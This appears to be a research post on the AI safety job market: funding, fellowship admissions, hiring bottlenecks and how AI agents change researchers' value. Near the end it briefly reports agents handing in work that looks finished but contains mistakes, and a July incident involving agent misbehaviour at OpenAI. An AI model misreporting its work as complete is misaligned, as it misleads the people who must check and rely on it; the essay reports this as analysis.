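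Recruiters have an interest in describing a shortage as severe, and Coefficient Giving uses both documents to ask readers to apply for jobs or start projects. Its actions are better evidence of the shortage than its statements. It closed an open call for proposals so that staff could work on other grants. It shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. An organisation with plenty of grantmakers would have had less reason to make these changes. They also show that the shortage depends partly on how carefully a funder checks each grant. Coefficient Giving spent faster without waiting for new staff by relaxing its procedures, though it is unknown how many more mistakes it made as a result.

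### How more money changes a researcher's value

Funding has recently grown faster than the field. Coefficient Giving's commitments came to about $320,000 for each of the 1,100 people McAleese counted in 2025. In 2026 they will exceed $700,000 per person, if the field has about 1,400 people. More money makes a researcher more productive if it buys her compute, a research engineer or a good manager, but it makes an additional researcher less valuable if it also attracts many others to the same problems.

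A simple model shows which effect is larger. Let the field's output be proportional to M^b, where M is annual spending, and let it also rise with the number of researchers, N. The exponent b measures how much additional money helps. Organisations' answers in the 2017 survey implied a value of 0.36 for money and 0.58 for people. If spending triples, the value of the next researcher, as a percentage of what it was before, is:

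| Growth in researchers | b = 0.36, power law for people (0.58) | b = 0.36, logarithm for people | b = 0.1, logarithm for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 149% | 149% | 112% |
| 21% | 137% | 123% | 92% |
| 40% | 129% | 106% | 80% |
| 100% | 111% | 74% | 56% |

If returns to people are logarithmic and b is 0.36, the field can grow by almost 50% before an additional researcher is worth less than at the start. If b is 0.1, it can grow by only 12%. The lower value would be more realistic if most of the new money went to higher pay for people already in the field, or went unspent because there were too few grantmakers. b probably also varies by subject, since a researcher who needs to run large experiments gains much more from a big compute budget than one who writes about policy.

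New money can also make a researcher harder to replace. If funders pay for ten posts and find only eight suitable people, each of the eight fills a post that would have stayed empty. In the 2024 survey, leaders valued filling a junior post about three times as much, on average, as getting their first choice instead of their second. Abundant money could therefore triple the value of a suitable candidate even if her work stayed the same. It does much less for someone employers consider not quite good enough, since they tend to leave posts empty rather than lower their standards.

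Abundant money also affects a software engineer's choice between doing research and donating part of her salary. If new donors multiply the field's budget, her donation to the same organisations will achieve less, so research becomes the better choice by comparison, even if the next researcher is worth no more than before.

### Where money is still scarce

*Open Thread 451* says that billionaires already fund most of the obvious causes, but that some partisan groups, especially political candidates, can't accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors. A $1,000 gift may therefore do more for a candidate than for a research laboratory with a $70 million grant.

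Political work is also limited by a shortage of organisations to fund. In *The Flood*, a 2026 essay about the coming donations, Leicht counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington and thinks most of them share a narrow view of tactics. He fears that new donors will either give these groups more than they can use wisely, and provoke a backlash, or give nothing. Muehlhauser described a similar shortage on the American right in *lukeprog's quick takes*, written while his employer was still called Open Philanthropy. He said that millions of dollars were available for right-of-centre policy groups concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, but years of searching had turned up only a few worth recommending. Someone who could found such a group would have been far more valuable than another donor to the existing ones.

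Growing organisations can also outgrow their funders. thezvi (2025), who advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that worthy applicants were hard to find then. By 2025 there were many, and a good number needed more money than the fund could provide.

Small grants are scarce because a funder's legal and administrative costs depend mainly on the number of grants, not their size, as one commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal pointed out. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away about $12 million in 2022, in grants that averaged very roughly $45,000. Distributing Resolution's $160 million in grants of that size would take about 3,500 grants. A funder with more money than staff will prefer one large grant to many small ones. *Open Thread 441*, from July 2026, announced a $1 million round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for projects to reduce existential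 risk from AI, enough for 20 to 200 projects. Newcomers who want a few months' pay to test an idea depend on rounds like this one, and most of the billion dollars from Coefficient Giving will reach them only if one of its grantees hires them.

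## What hiring shows: interviews, applications and placements

MATS has twice asked organisations in the field whom they want to hire. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews for MATS with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. In late 2025, John Teichman alone conducted and analysed another 23 for MATS, mostly with founders, team leaders and people who hire. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, talked to few people in governance, and calls the result a synthesis of impressions.

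MATS trains researchers for many of the organisations it interviewed, so it has an interest in finding that they need more researchers. The employers it knows best are also likely to be those that hire its fellows.

### What employers asked for

The 2024 study sorts researchers into three types. A Connector links theory to experiment and opens up new lines of research. An Iterator runs experiments quickly, usually within an established line of research, and uses each result to choose the next experiment. An Amplifier knows enough to do research but is most useful managing people and projects.

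| Type of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Few organisations wanted Connectors, since most small groups exist to pursue their founder's idea and have little use for a second person with ideas of their own. A reader pointed out that asking current organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Employers' answers don't count people who could start a valuable new line of research elsewhere.

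A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were the team's most important vacancy. The study's lead writer replied that this fit the results, because each additional manager allows an organisation to hire five to ten more Iterators. Many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The writer credited a manager with about half of a team's output, so a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees if the organisation could not otherwise have hired the team.

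The writer also thought that each of the main lines of research could take on more than 100 additional Iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, money. If so, there was still plenty of work to do in 2024, and each additional Iterator added less mainly because managers were scarce, as in the invented field of mentors and juniors.

By late 2025, employers' answers were mostly about the shortage of supervisors. They said they could not spare senior people to train juniors, so they hired only applicants who needed little supervision. The best evidence for an applicant was that someone the employer trusted had already worked with her. Some employers found even a three-month fellowship too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision.

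Employers also expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, because AI systems would do more of it. Most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years. This forecast deserves some weight because it is awkward for MATS, which says it mainly produces Iterators. But nobody has formally checked whether the 2024 answers proved accurate, and the people interviewed that year disagreed about what the field would need later.

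### How many people are trying to get in

The field-builders Kairos and Constellation expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows across about 20 programmes in 2026. That is an average of 100 to 125 per programme, about the size of one MATS programme. Pivotal, another fellowship, had only 38 places in 2025, according to *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*. The total must therefore depend on programmes that are much larger or run several times a year. The total also counts some people more than once. Of 647 alumni of nine of the more advanced fellowships, 139 had done at least one other.

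In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS reported that applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from would-be mentors 2.2-fold, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, the number of MATS applicants per working researcher doubles about every two years. Kidd used the figures to argue that the field should value founders and field-builders more, and he acknowledged that he is both.

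The 1.25 figure is close to Stephen McAleese's fitted growth rates, which are probably somewhat low. The 1.8 figure may already be out of date. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd put the acceptance rate for summer 2025 at 4.3%. MATS had 98 fellows that summer, so it must have received about 2,300 applications. A year later it received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Applications therefore seem to have levelled off, at least for the summer programme.

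MATS has become far harder to enter since summer 2022, when it accepted 33% of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports acceptance rates below 3% for many fellowships, but these rates exaggerate the difficulty of getting in somewhere, because people apply to several. If every programme accepted 3%, 2,000 fellows would imply almost 70,000 applications. If the average applicant sent five, about one person in seven would get a place.

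For many fellows, getting a job afterwards looks harder than getting the fellowship. Suppose 1,400 people work in AI safety, their number grows by 25% a year, and another 10% leave each year and are replaced. The field then hires about 490 people a year, enough to employ a fifth to a quarter of the fellows. If 3,000 people work in the field, as some insiders estimate, there is room for about half. Not all fellows are looking for jobs, since some will return to their degrees and others already work in the field. But most of the year's fellows can't move into new AI safety jobs unless the field is much larger than McAleese's count or is growing much faster.

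### Where fellows go

MATS claims in its recruiting notices that 80% of its earlier fellows work on AI safety or security. Its 2024 survey gives a similar figure of 78%, made up of 49% who had a job or internship in alignment or control and 29% who were doing alignment research independently. The survey received replies from 72 former fellows, 46% of those who had taken part in the first four programmes. If none of the people who didn't reply had stayed in the field, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them had, it would be 90%.

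Fellows who finished more recently have had less time to find work. MATS reported on 36 fellows who stayed on for an extension of the programme in 2024. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but a third were doing independent research and only 6% had joined technical safety organisations. Another 17% had not found employment.

In a later notice, MATS applies the figure of about 80% to its alumni in general and gives a total of 446 fellows. That would put about 360 of them in the field, equal to more than half of the 620 technical staff counted in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Some of the 360 work on governance, but the comparison is another sign that McAleese's count is too low.

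Other fellowships probably place fewer people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, with reservations, an estimated placement rate of about 80% for several programmes together. The estimate is weak because it rests on a quick reading of public profiles with no fixed definition of AI safety work. About 30 of the people in that sample, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams, where they may have been speeding up the technology the fellowships aim to make safer. One commenter on Kidd's article, who helped with recruiting workshops in 2018–2020, recalled that the participant he had most obviously influenced went on to build more capable systems at OpenAI.

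A placement rate also doesn't measure how much a programme adds. Kidd told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that MATS chooses the best people rather than those it can change most. Many of the people it chooses would presumably have entered the field anyway, though perhaps later.

Former fellows' accounts of how MATS helped them suggest that part of the benefit is an advantage over other job applicants. In a 2025 survey with 123 replies, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, whereas a stronger CV mostly helps a fellow get a job ahead of someone else. A good reference can do the same, but it can also help an employer choose the right person. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact because successful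 alumni are more likely to reply.

### What the vacancies ask for

80,000 Hours' job board listed 3,654 vacancies in AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026, about 1,200 a year. Its staff label each vacancy with the main skills it requires, and many vacancies have more than one label.

| Skill | All vacancies | Leadership vacancies (349) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 34% |
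| Software engineering | 21% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52% |

The 43% amounts to about 520 research vacancies a year, or one for every four or five research fellows expected in 2026. This ratio is close to the estimate from the field's growth, although both are rough. Organisations fill many posts, especially senior ones, without advertising them, and a single advertisement can lead to several hires. Vacancies in 2026 may also be well above the three-year average.

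The leadership column suggests that a good researcher is not an obvious candidate to run an organisation, though employers may take some technical knowledge for granted. Few fellowships teach information security, though the leading AI companies asked for it in almost half of their vacancies, more often than they asked for research skills.

Vacancies show what employers want, but not what they have trouble finding. Research could be the most common requirement and still be the easiest to meet. Kairos and Constellation say this is roughly the case. They report that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a post for a programme manager, recruiter or chief of staff may attract hundreds of applicants, with only zero to five of them qualified. They conclude that additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially outside the top 10% of research talent.

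They based this on their own hiring, anecdotes from organisations they know, and conversations with about 30 senior people. They gave no counts of vacancies or applicants, and they published no method for identifying the top 10%. They made the argument while announcing a residency to train 15 to 30 people for these other jobs, so they had a reason to present researchers as plentiful. But Constellation also runs a research fellowship and would gain from saying that researchers were scarce. The claim also fits what employers told MATS about juniors. It is best treated as informed opinion about the direction of change, since they did not estimate how much less the next researcher adds.

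### Why organisations reject people they say they need

Applicants who read that AI safety needs more people and are then rejected repeatedly often conclude that somebody is misleading them. 80,000 Hours has tried to explain the rejections by naming the specific skills the field needs. Hiring data let us test that explanation against three others: poor selection, too few mentors and standards that are too high.

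Many candidates for jobs outside research are rejected because they lack the right skills. Employers told MATS that technically strong candidates for governance jobs often didn't know how government works, and that people learn most of this by working in government. Jobs building safety measures into a company's products require experienced software engineers who can handle a huge existing codebase. The AI companies usually fill these jobs from their own staff, so outsiders have little chance to learn the work first.

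Skills are a weaker explanation for research posts if those posts really do attract dozens of qualified people. Of the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 804 reached review by mentors. The mentors invited 519 of them to a test or interview and ranked 189, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. So for every two people who received an offer, mentors had judged one more good enough to rank. The number of suitable people may be higher, because a mentor with two places has little reason to rank ten candidates.

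#### Selection

Applications are a poor guide to how well someone will do. MATS (2026) compared what it knew about applicants with the ratings mentors later gave them, and concluded that applications explain at most about 25% of the variation. However, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports 8%, 34% and 26% for individual programmes, so 25% is closer to the middle of the range than to the top. Each result is based on only 55 to 67 fellows. MATS calls fine distinctions within the top fifth of applicants largely guesswork.

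In three programmes, applicants who scored higher on a timed coding test were more likely to be admitted, but their mentors did not rate them any higher afterwards. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found something similar in American programmes that train doctors to be researchers. None of the measures they examined predicted how applicants would perform, even when they compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth.

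These comparisons understate how well selection works, because only the people who got in have ratings. If MATS admits weak coders only when they are impressive in some other way, coding scores will look useless among fellows even if they are informative among applicants. MATS thinks its scoring identifies people who are unlikely to succeed.

Even so, many applicants just below the cutoff must be as good as those above it. Suppose scores explain a quarter of the variation in performance among all applicants, both follow a bell curve, and MATS admits the top 5.7%. A randomly chosen person from the next 5.7% would then do better than a randomly chosen fellow about 40% of the time. When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, including some with AI safety research experience.

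Poor selection can therefore explain why a particular good applicant is rejected, but not why so few people are accepted, because perfect selection would only fill the same 126 places with better people. An easier improvement is to keep rejected applicants from leaving the field. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes that organisations hiring for similar skills share candidates, and that rejection letters direct people to other opportunities.

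#### Mentors

MATS turns away many people who want to supervise, even though a shortage of mentors should be the first thing to limit a fellowship. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked MATS for a total of 223 fellows, when it expected to take 80. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people applied to be mentors for summer 2026, and estimated that MATS couldn't use 100 to 150 of the good ones. MATS passes their names to other programmes. Its size evidently depends on something else, such as its budget, its offices and the number of staff who support the fellows.

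In the same interview, Kidd still called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. The two statements are compatible because a MATS mentor supervises two or three fellows for twelve weeks, while MATS pays the fellows and its research managers help. An employer has to supervise and pay a junior researcher for years. Many researchers can mentor for MATS, but far fewer seem to have time for that longer commitment. If so, expanding fellowships would let more people into the programme but leave more of them waiting for jobs afterwards, unless some of the additional fellows soon became supervisors themselves.

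#### Standards

Some employers may ask for too much, especially fellowships that leave places empty while rejecting 97% of applicants. In the job figures from Kairos and Constellation, a "qualified" applicant had to be competent, strongly committed to reducing the risks from AI, and already know the field. Employers disagree about whether prior knowledge of AI safety is necessary. Some say an experienced manager can learn enough in a few weeks, and one organisation hired a senior person with no background in AI safety who soon made it much more efficient. Others think a research manager without that background would struggle.

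High standards are reasonable if a weak hire would take up a lot of a senior person's time, and most employers say this would happen. Mentors' average ratings of participants stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four programmes MATS compared, which is slight evidence that a programme can expand without taking noticeably weaker people. But mentors may grade each group against its own members. In the comments on Kidd's article, one critic thought it very obvious that the typical fellow had become worse, mainly in understanding why AI might be dangerous. Kidd replied that technical ability had consistently risen. Someone who had attended both an early and a recent programme thought quality had slipped slightly, though the early one also had more very weak participants.

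The best explanation depends on the job. Junior research hiring is probably limited mainly by the number of posts and available supervisors, and noisy selection decides which of many suitable applicants get in. For senior and non-research posts, suitable people seem to be scarce, partly because the requirements are narrow. The claim that the field needs more people is therefore true of senior and non-research posts, but most rejected applicants want junior research posts.

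### The first choice and the runner-up

How much a successful applicant adds to the field depends on what the rejected applicants do instead. Suppose a safety organisation has one research post. Its first choice would produce 100 units of useful work a year and the runner-up 80. If she turns the job down, she will work outside AI safety and the runner-up will take it. If she accepts, her contribution depends on where he goes next.

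| What the runner-up does if she takes the job | Her contribution, real gap of 20 | Real gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves AI safety | 20 | 5 |
| Takes another safety job, where he produces 60, from someone who would have produced 55 and now leaves | 25 | 10 |
| Produces 60 in a safety job that would have stayed empty | 80 | 65 |

In the last row, she produces 100 and he produces 60. Without her, he would have produced 80 in her job, so the field gains 80. If the organisation would have left the post empty rather than hire him, the field gains her full 100.

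The right-hand column allows for mistakes in judging candidates. If an employer's scores consist of true ability plus random error, and ability accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores, an apparent gap of 20 will on average be a real gap of 5. Employers who use long interviews and work tests should do better, but they too will tend to overrate their favourite. Leaders in the 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement thought the first choice typically adds a fifth to a third of the value of filling a post, and they may have overrated their first choices in the same way.

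A larger applicant pool doesn't necessarily make the best applicant easier to replace. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated pools of different sizes. If ability follows a bell curve, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as the pool grows and settles at about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability is log-normal, so that a few people are many times better than the rest, a larger pool is more likely to contain someone exceptional, and the gap can widen. 80,000 Hours suspected that research ability is closer to log-normal but was very unsure. It also noted that exceptional people may not apply, and that errors in judging applicants shrink the gap in both cases.

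The result changes when an organisation hires many people at once. In the log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was about a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. A fellowship with 120 places has its cutoff much further down the list, where neighbouring applicants are almost identical. The last person admitted therefore adds very little if the first person rejected would have used the place equally well and now leaves the field. If the rejected person instead gets into another fellowship or finds a job that would have stayed empty, the last person admitted adds almost as much as if there had been no competition.

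Someone who creates a job is much harder to replace than someone who fills one. A commenter on Kidd's article said the question about a founder is often whether the organisation and its jobs would exist at all without her. One former MATS fellow said that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without the programme. Another commenter warned that founding a good organisation usually takes experience in the field, because founders have to make hard decisions with little feedback and no mentor.

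A funder who pays for the 121st place in a fellowship is in a similar position to a founder. The person who gets the place may be indistinguishable from the next applicant, but without the funder neither would have had it. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, applicants just below MATS's admission cutoff would perform about 0.7 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 1.0 for those it admitted, so the additional fellows would be only slightly weaker. Whether the field gains much from them depends on whether somebody hires and supervises them after the twelve weeks.

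## Whether AI systems replace or multiply human researchers

Many fellows who need a job after their twelve weeks hope to do junior technical work, but employers expect AI agents to do more and more of it. An agent is a language model that can write code, run it and act on the results for hours at a time. Agents add to the field's labour, so they may do the research that an additional researcher would have done, which would make adding her less valuable. But they also let her run several projects at once, which makes each hour of her time more valuable.

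Whether AI systems mainly replace human researchers or multiply their output depends on which tasks still need a person. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, each project takes one person eight weeks of execution (writing code and running experiments) and two weeks of judgment (choosing the question and deciding whether to believe the answer). Each researcher finishes five projects in a 50-week year. If agents take over all the execution, each researcher can spend the whole year on judgment and finish 25. Alternatively, agents might complete 2,000 projects a year by themselves while people work as before. The field finishes 2,500 projects a year in both cases, but an additional researcher adds 25 projects in the first case and only five in the second.

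| | Projects the next researcher adds | Her value relative to before, square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Agents do the execution | 25 | 224% | 100% |
| Agents do whole projects alone | 5 | 45% | 20% |

If returns to research are logarithmic, agents that multiply everyone's output fivefold don't change the value of the next researcher. She completes five times as many projects, but so does the rest of the field, so each of hers adds a fifth as much. Her value rises only if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically. Even when agents multiply researchers' output, a recruit who can execute projects but lacks research judgment adds nothing, because agents already do what she can do.

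Agents that take over only part of the execution have a smaller effect. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, pointed out that if coding takes half the time and nothing can replace the work in the other half, making coding instant can at most double output.

### Speed-ups on well-specified work

The most detailed measurement of AI speeding up research covers Anthropic's progress in making models more capable, not its safety work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would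 not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, but other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

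METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone raised it by roughly 80%. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The two figures are consistent if about half of the work goes 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, which makes the work as a whole 1.85 times as fast. Staff may also overestimate their own gains. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic told METR that the help came mainly from AI assisting people and much less from AI working alone. So far, Anthropic looks more like the second row of the table than the third, which favours people who can direct several agents.

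OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same data, adds a 29% success rate for building the environments in which companies train and test models. Much safety research consists of building such tests, and an engineer who can build them is harder to replace than one who monitors training runs.

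By October, OpenAI's agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days for each day a researcher worked. This figure measures running time, not useful output, as Jungco (2026) explained about an earlier version of it in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, so it shouldn't be counted as 5.7 extra researchers. OpenAI's own capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while a similar index has risen by 14 a year since late 2024. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the two use different benchmarks, but the first rate is only about 17% higher, far less than the nearly sevenfold increase in researchers that 5.7 extra for each existing one would represent.

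Google DeepMind reported in October that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes, so agents made about 12% alone. The figure doesn't measure how long people spent on each change. If steering takes five minutes, agents may be multiplying each engineer's output many times, though Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its overall progress.

Benchmarks give a more impressive picture. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. OpenAI's agents, however, finished slightly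 less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its staff gave them, so their horizon on everyday work was about three hours, a ninth of METR's figure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate what agents can do because real work is messier, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents and may choose harder ones as models improve. It still suggests that someone planning a career around the 27-hour figure would expect to be replaced sooner than they will be.

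### Choosing problems and judging results

Most of these gains are on tasks that a computer can score. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's own caution that the doubling at Anthropic may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

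METR asked AI agents to do a messy piece of safety research, designing new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people. The first result is strong evidence that experienced evaluation designers are better than agents at this work, at least for now. It is weaker evidence about newcomers, whose first proposals METR might not have been able to use either.

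People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI asked staff where the main ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, came from. Those who worked on safety and the later stages of training said people had come up with all of them, though models had helped carry them out. Some who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage, had developed ideas jointly with an AI agent. One of them thought he was still better than the agent at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

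Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August. This is weaker evidence about the agents' ability, because it partly reflects company policy. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that people set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and it might keep that rule even if agents could do both well.

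Having to check agents' work limits how much agents can multiply a researcher's output. Suppose a task would take her three hours, and she can tell in one hour whether an agent has done it properly. If it hasn't, she does the task herself.

| Agent's success rate | Her time per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.6 hours | 46% |
| 46% | 2.6 hours | 13% |
| 25% | 3.25 hours | None (she loses 15 minutes) |

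If checking took two hours, she would lose time even at a 46% success rate. A safety result can be much harder to check than code, since a wrong one may look right until somebody relies on it. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents sometimes hand in work that seems finished but contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. This raises the value of people who can find such mistakes quickly or invent faster checks.

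Agents also change what a supervisor does. Fortune reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle most of those problems. A mentor who spent half her time on such questions could in principle take eight juniors instead of four, but some of that time was teaching. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in 2025, and *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that staff often asked Claude, the company's AI model, questions they would once have asked a colleague, which left fewer chances for mentorship. If juniors learn judgment mainly by working alongside senior people, agents could make it harder to train them as mentors, even while making them easier to employ.

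### Buying compute instead of hiring

A funder might conclude that she would get more from buying agents for the researchers she already supports than from funding another researcher. Agents need no training or visa, she can rent more of them the same day, and she can stop paying as soon as they prove useless. OpenAI's staff seem to value agents highly. When OpenAI asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up for three months to keep the best coding agents, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute.

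Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents do as much as ten without. Whether replacing four people with agents saves money depends on how heavily the other six use them. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, agents for six people would cost $3.6 million a year, which is less than the cost of four researchers only if each costs more than $900,000. Some staff at the leading companies may cost that much, but few people at a safety non-profit do. At the mid-August median of about $600 a day, the break-even cost falls to $225,000 per researcher, provided that six people using agents that lightly still do the work of ten. A non-profit should therefore probably buy its researchers a moderate amount of agent time before it hires anyone else, and then compare the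 value of another hire with that of more agent time.

The same answer implies that a researcher with agents gets about two-thirds more done than one without, so agents make each remaining researcher more productive even where they let a team shrink. But if the budget for agents is fixed, a new recruit takes some agent time from her colleagues and adds less than this estimate suggests.

In July, METR (2026) proposed comparing spending on AI agents and on people by measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. With less than that budget, the agent achieves more than a person would for the same money, and with more, it achieves less. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which volunteers had already improved 82 times. METR estimated, with great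 uncertainty, that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% improvement in speed.

Each model could spend up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were noise. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work would have been expected to bring 4%. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the agents' ideas usable in principle, but many were not very original.

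If safety research worked the same way, a funder with $1 million should spend it on agents if she has 400 small problems and on a person if she has one hard problem. Better models have appeared since July, so the horizon has presumably risen. But the speedrun suits agents better than most safety research does, because a clock scores every attempt.

### Whether a newcomer will be ready in time

The best argument against training new researchers is the trend toward automated research. OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, by September 2026, and by its own measurements it succeeded. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028, for work on alignment as well as on deep learning in general. Benjamin Todd has extrapolated Anthropic's figures to near-full automation of its research by the end of 2027.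 METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident that it had found them all. A student who begins a four-year course now will finish in late 2030. If OpenAI meets its goal or Todd's extrapolation holds, agents will have had more than two years to take over the work she trained for.

Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that AI agents take over safety research entirely, after which human researchers add nothing. The higher that chance, the more a delay in starting work reduces a researcher's expected contribution. Someone who could start now should therefore spend time on training only if it makes her much more productive.

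| Chance of takeover each year | Chance there is still work after 4 years | Productivity gain needed from 1 year of training | From 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 30% | 24% | 1.4 times | 4.2 times |
| 50% | 6% | 2 times | 16 times |

A doctorate that doubles someone's output is still worthwhile at a rate of 10% a year but not at 30%, where a one-year route into the field is much safer. This calculation applies only to people who can already contribute. A school-leaver who can't yet contribute gives up no research by training, but a funder who pays for her training could have spent the money on something that produces results sooner.

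The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that people add nothing after the takeover. OpenAI's planned researcher would work under human supervision, which requires people who can recognise a bad result. Safety research, unlike chip design, also has to determine whether an AI system can be trusted, and nobody should simply accept that system's own research on the question, however capable it is. Another model could do some of the checking, but it might share the first one's faults.

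The best argument for adding people now is that their work could improve everything agents do later. In the earlier example, agents finish 2,000 projects a year on their own. A researcher who finishes five of her own adds little, but if she devises a test that makes the agents' projects 1% more useful, she adds the equivalent of 20 a year. The test has to exist before the agents' research begins to influence what companies do, so work in 2027 is more useful than the same work in 2031. But only a minority of researchers will produce anything like this. Judging by METR's results, they will probably be mostly people who already know how to design evaluations.

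Faster progress could also make their work more important. In 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez warns that each round of AI-assisted development leaves less time to verify that a new model is safe before it helps to build the next. If agents double the pace of capability research but speed up the less well-specified parts of safety research by only a quarter, those parts advance by 1.25 years' worth of work for every two years' worth of capability progress. To keep the old balance, the field would need 60% more human work on those parts.

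At OpenAI, where researchers have more agents than almost anyone, documented human working time on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and staff transferred from other work. OpenAI says the growth sped up after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so part of the demand came from the agents' own misbehaviour. Companies may cut these jobs once agents can do them. For now, an experienced engineer who could learn to direct and check agents within a few months has good reason to start. A student facing four years of training takes a bigger risk, because safety research may no longer need human judgment in 2030.
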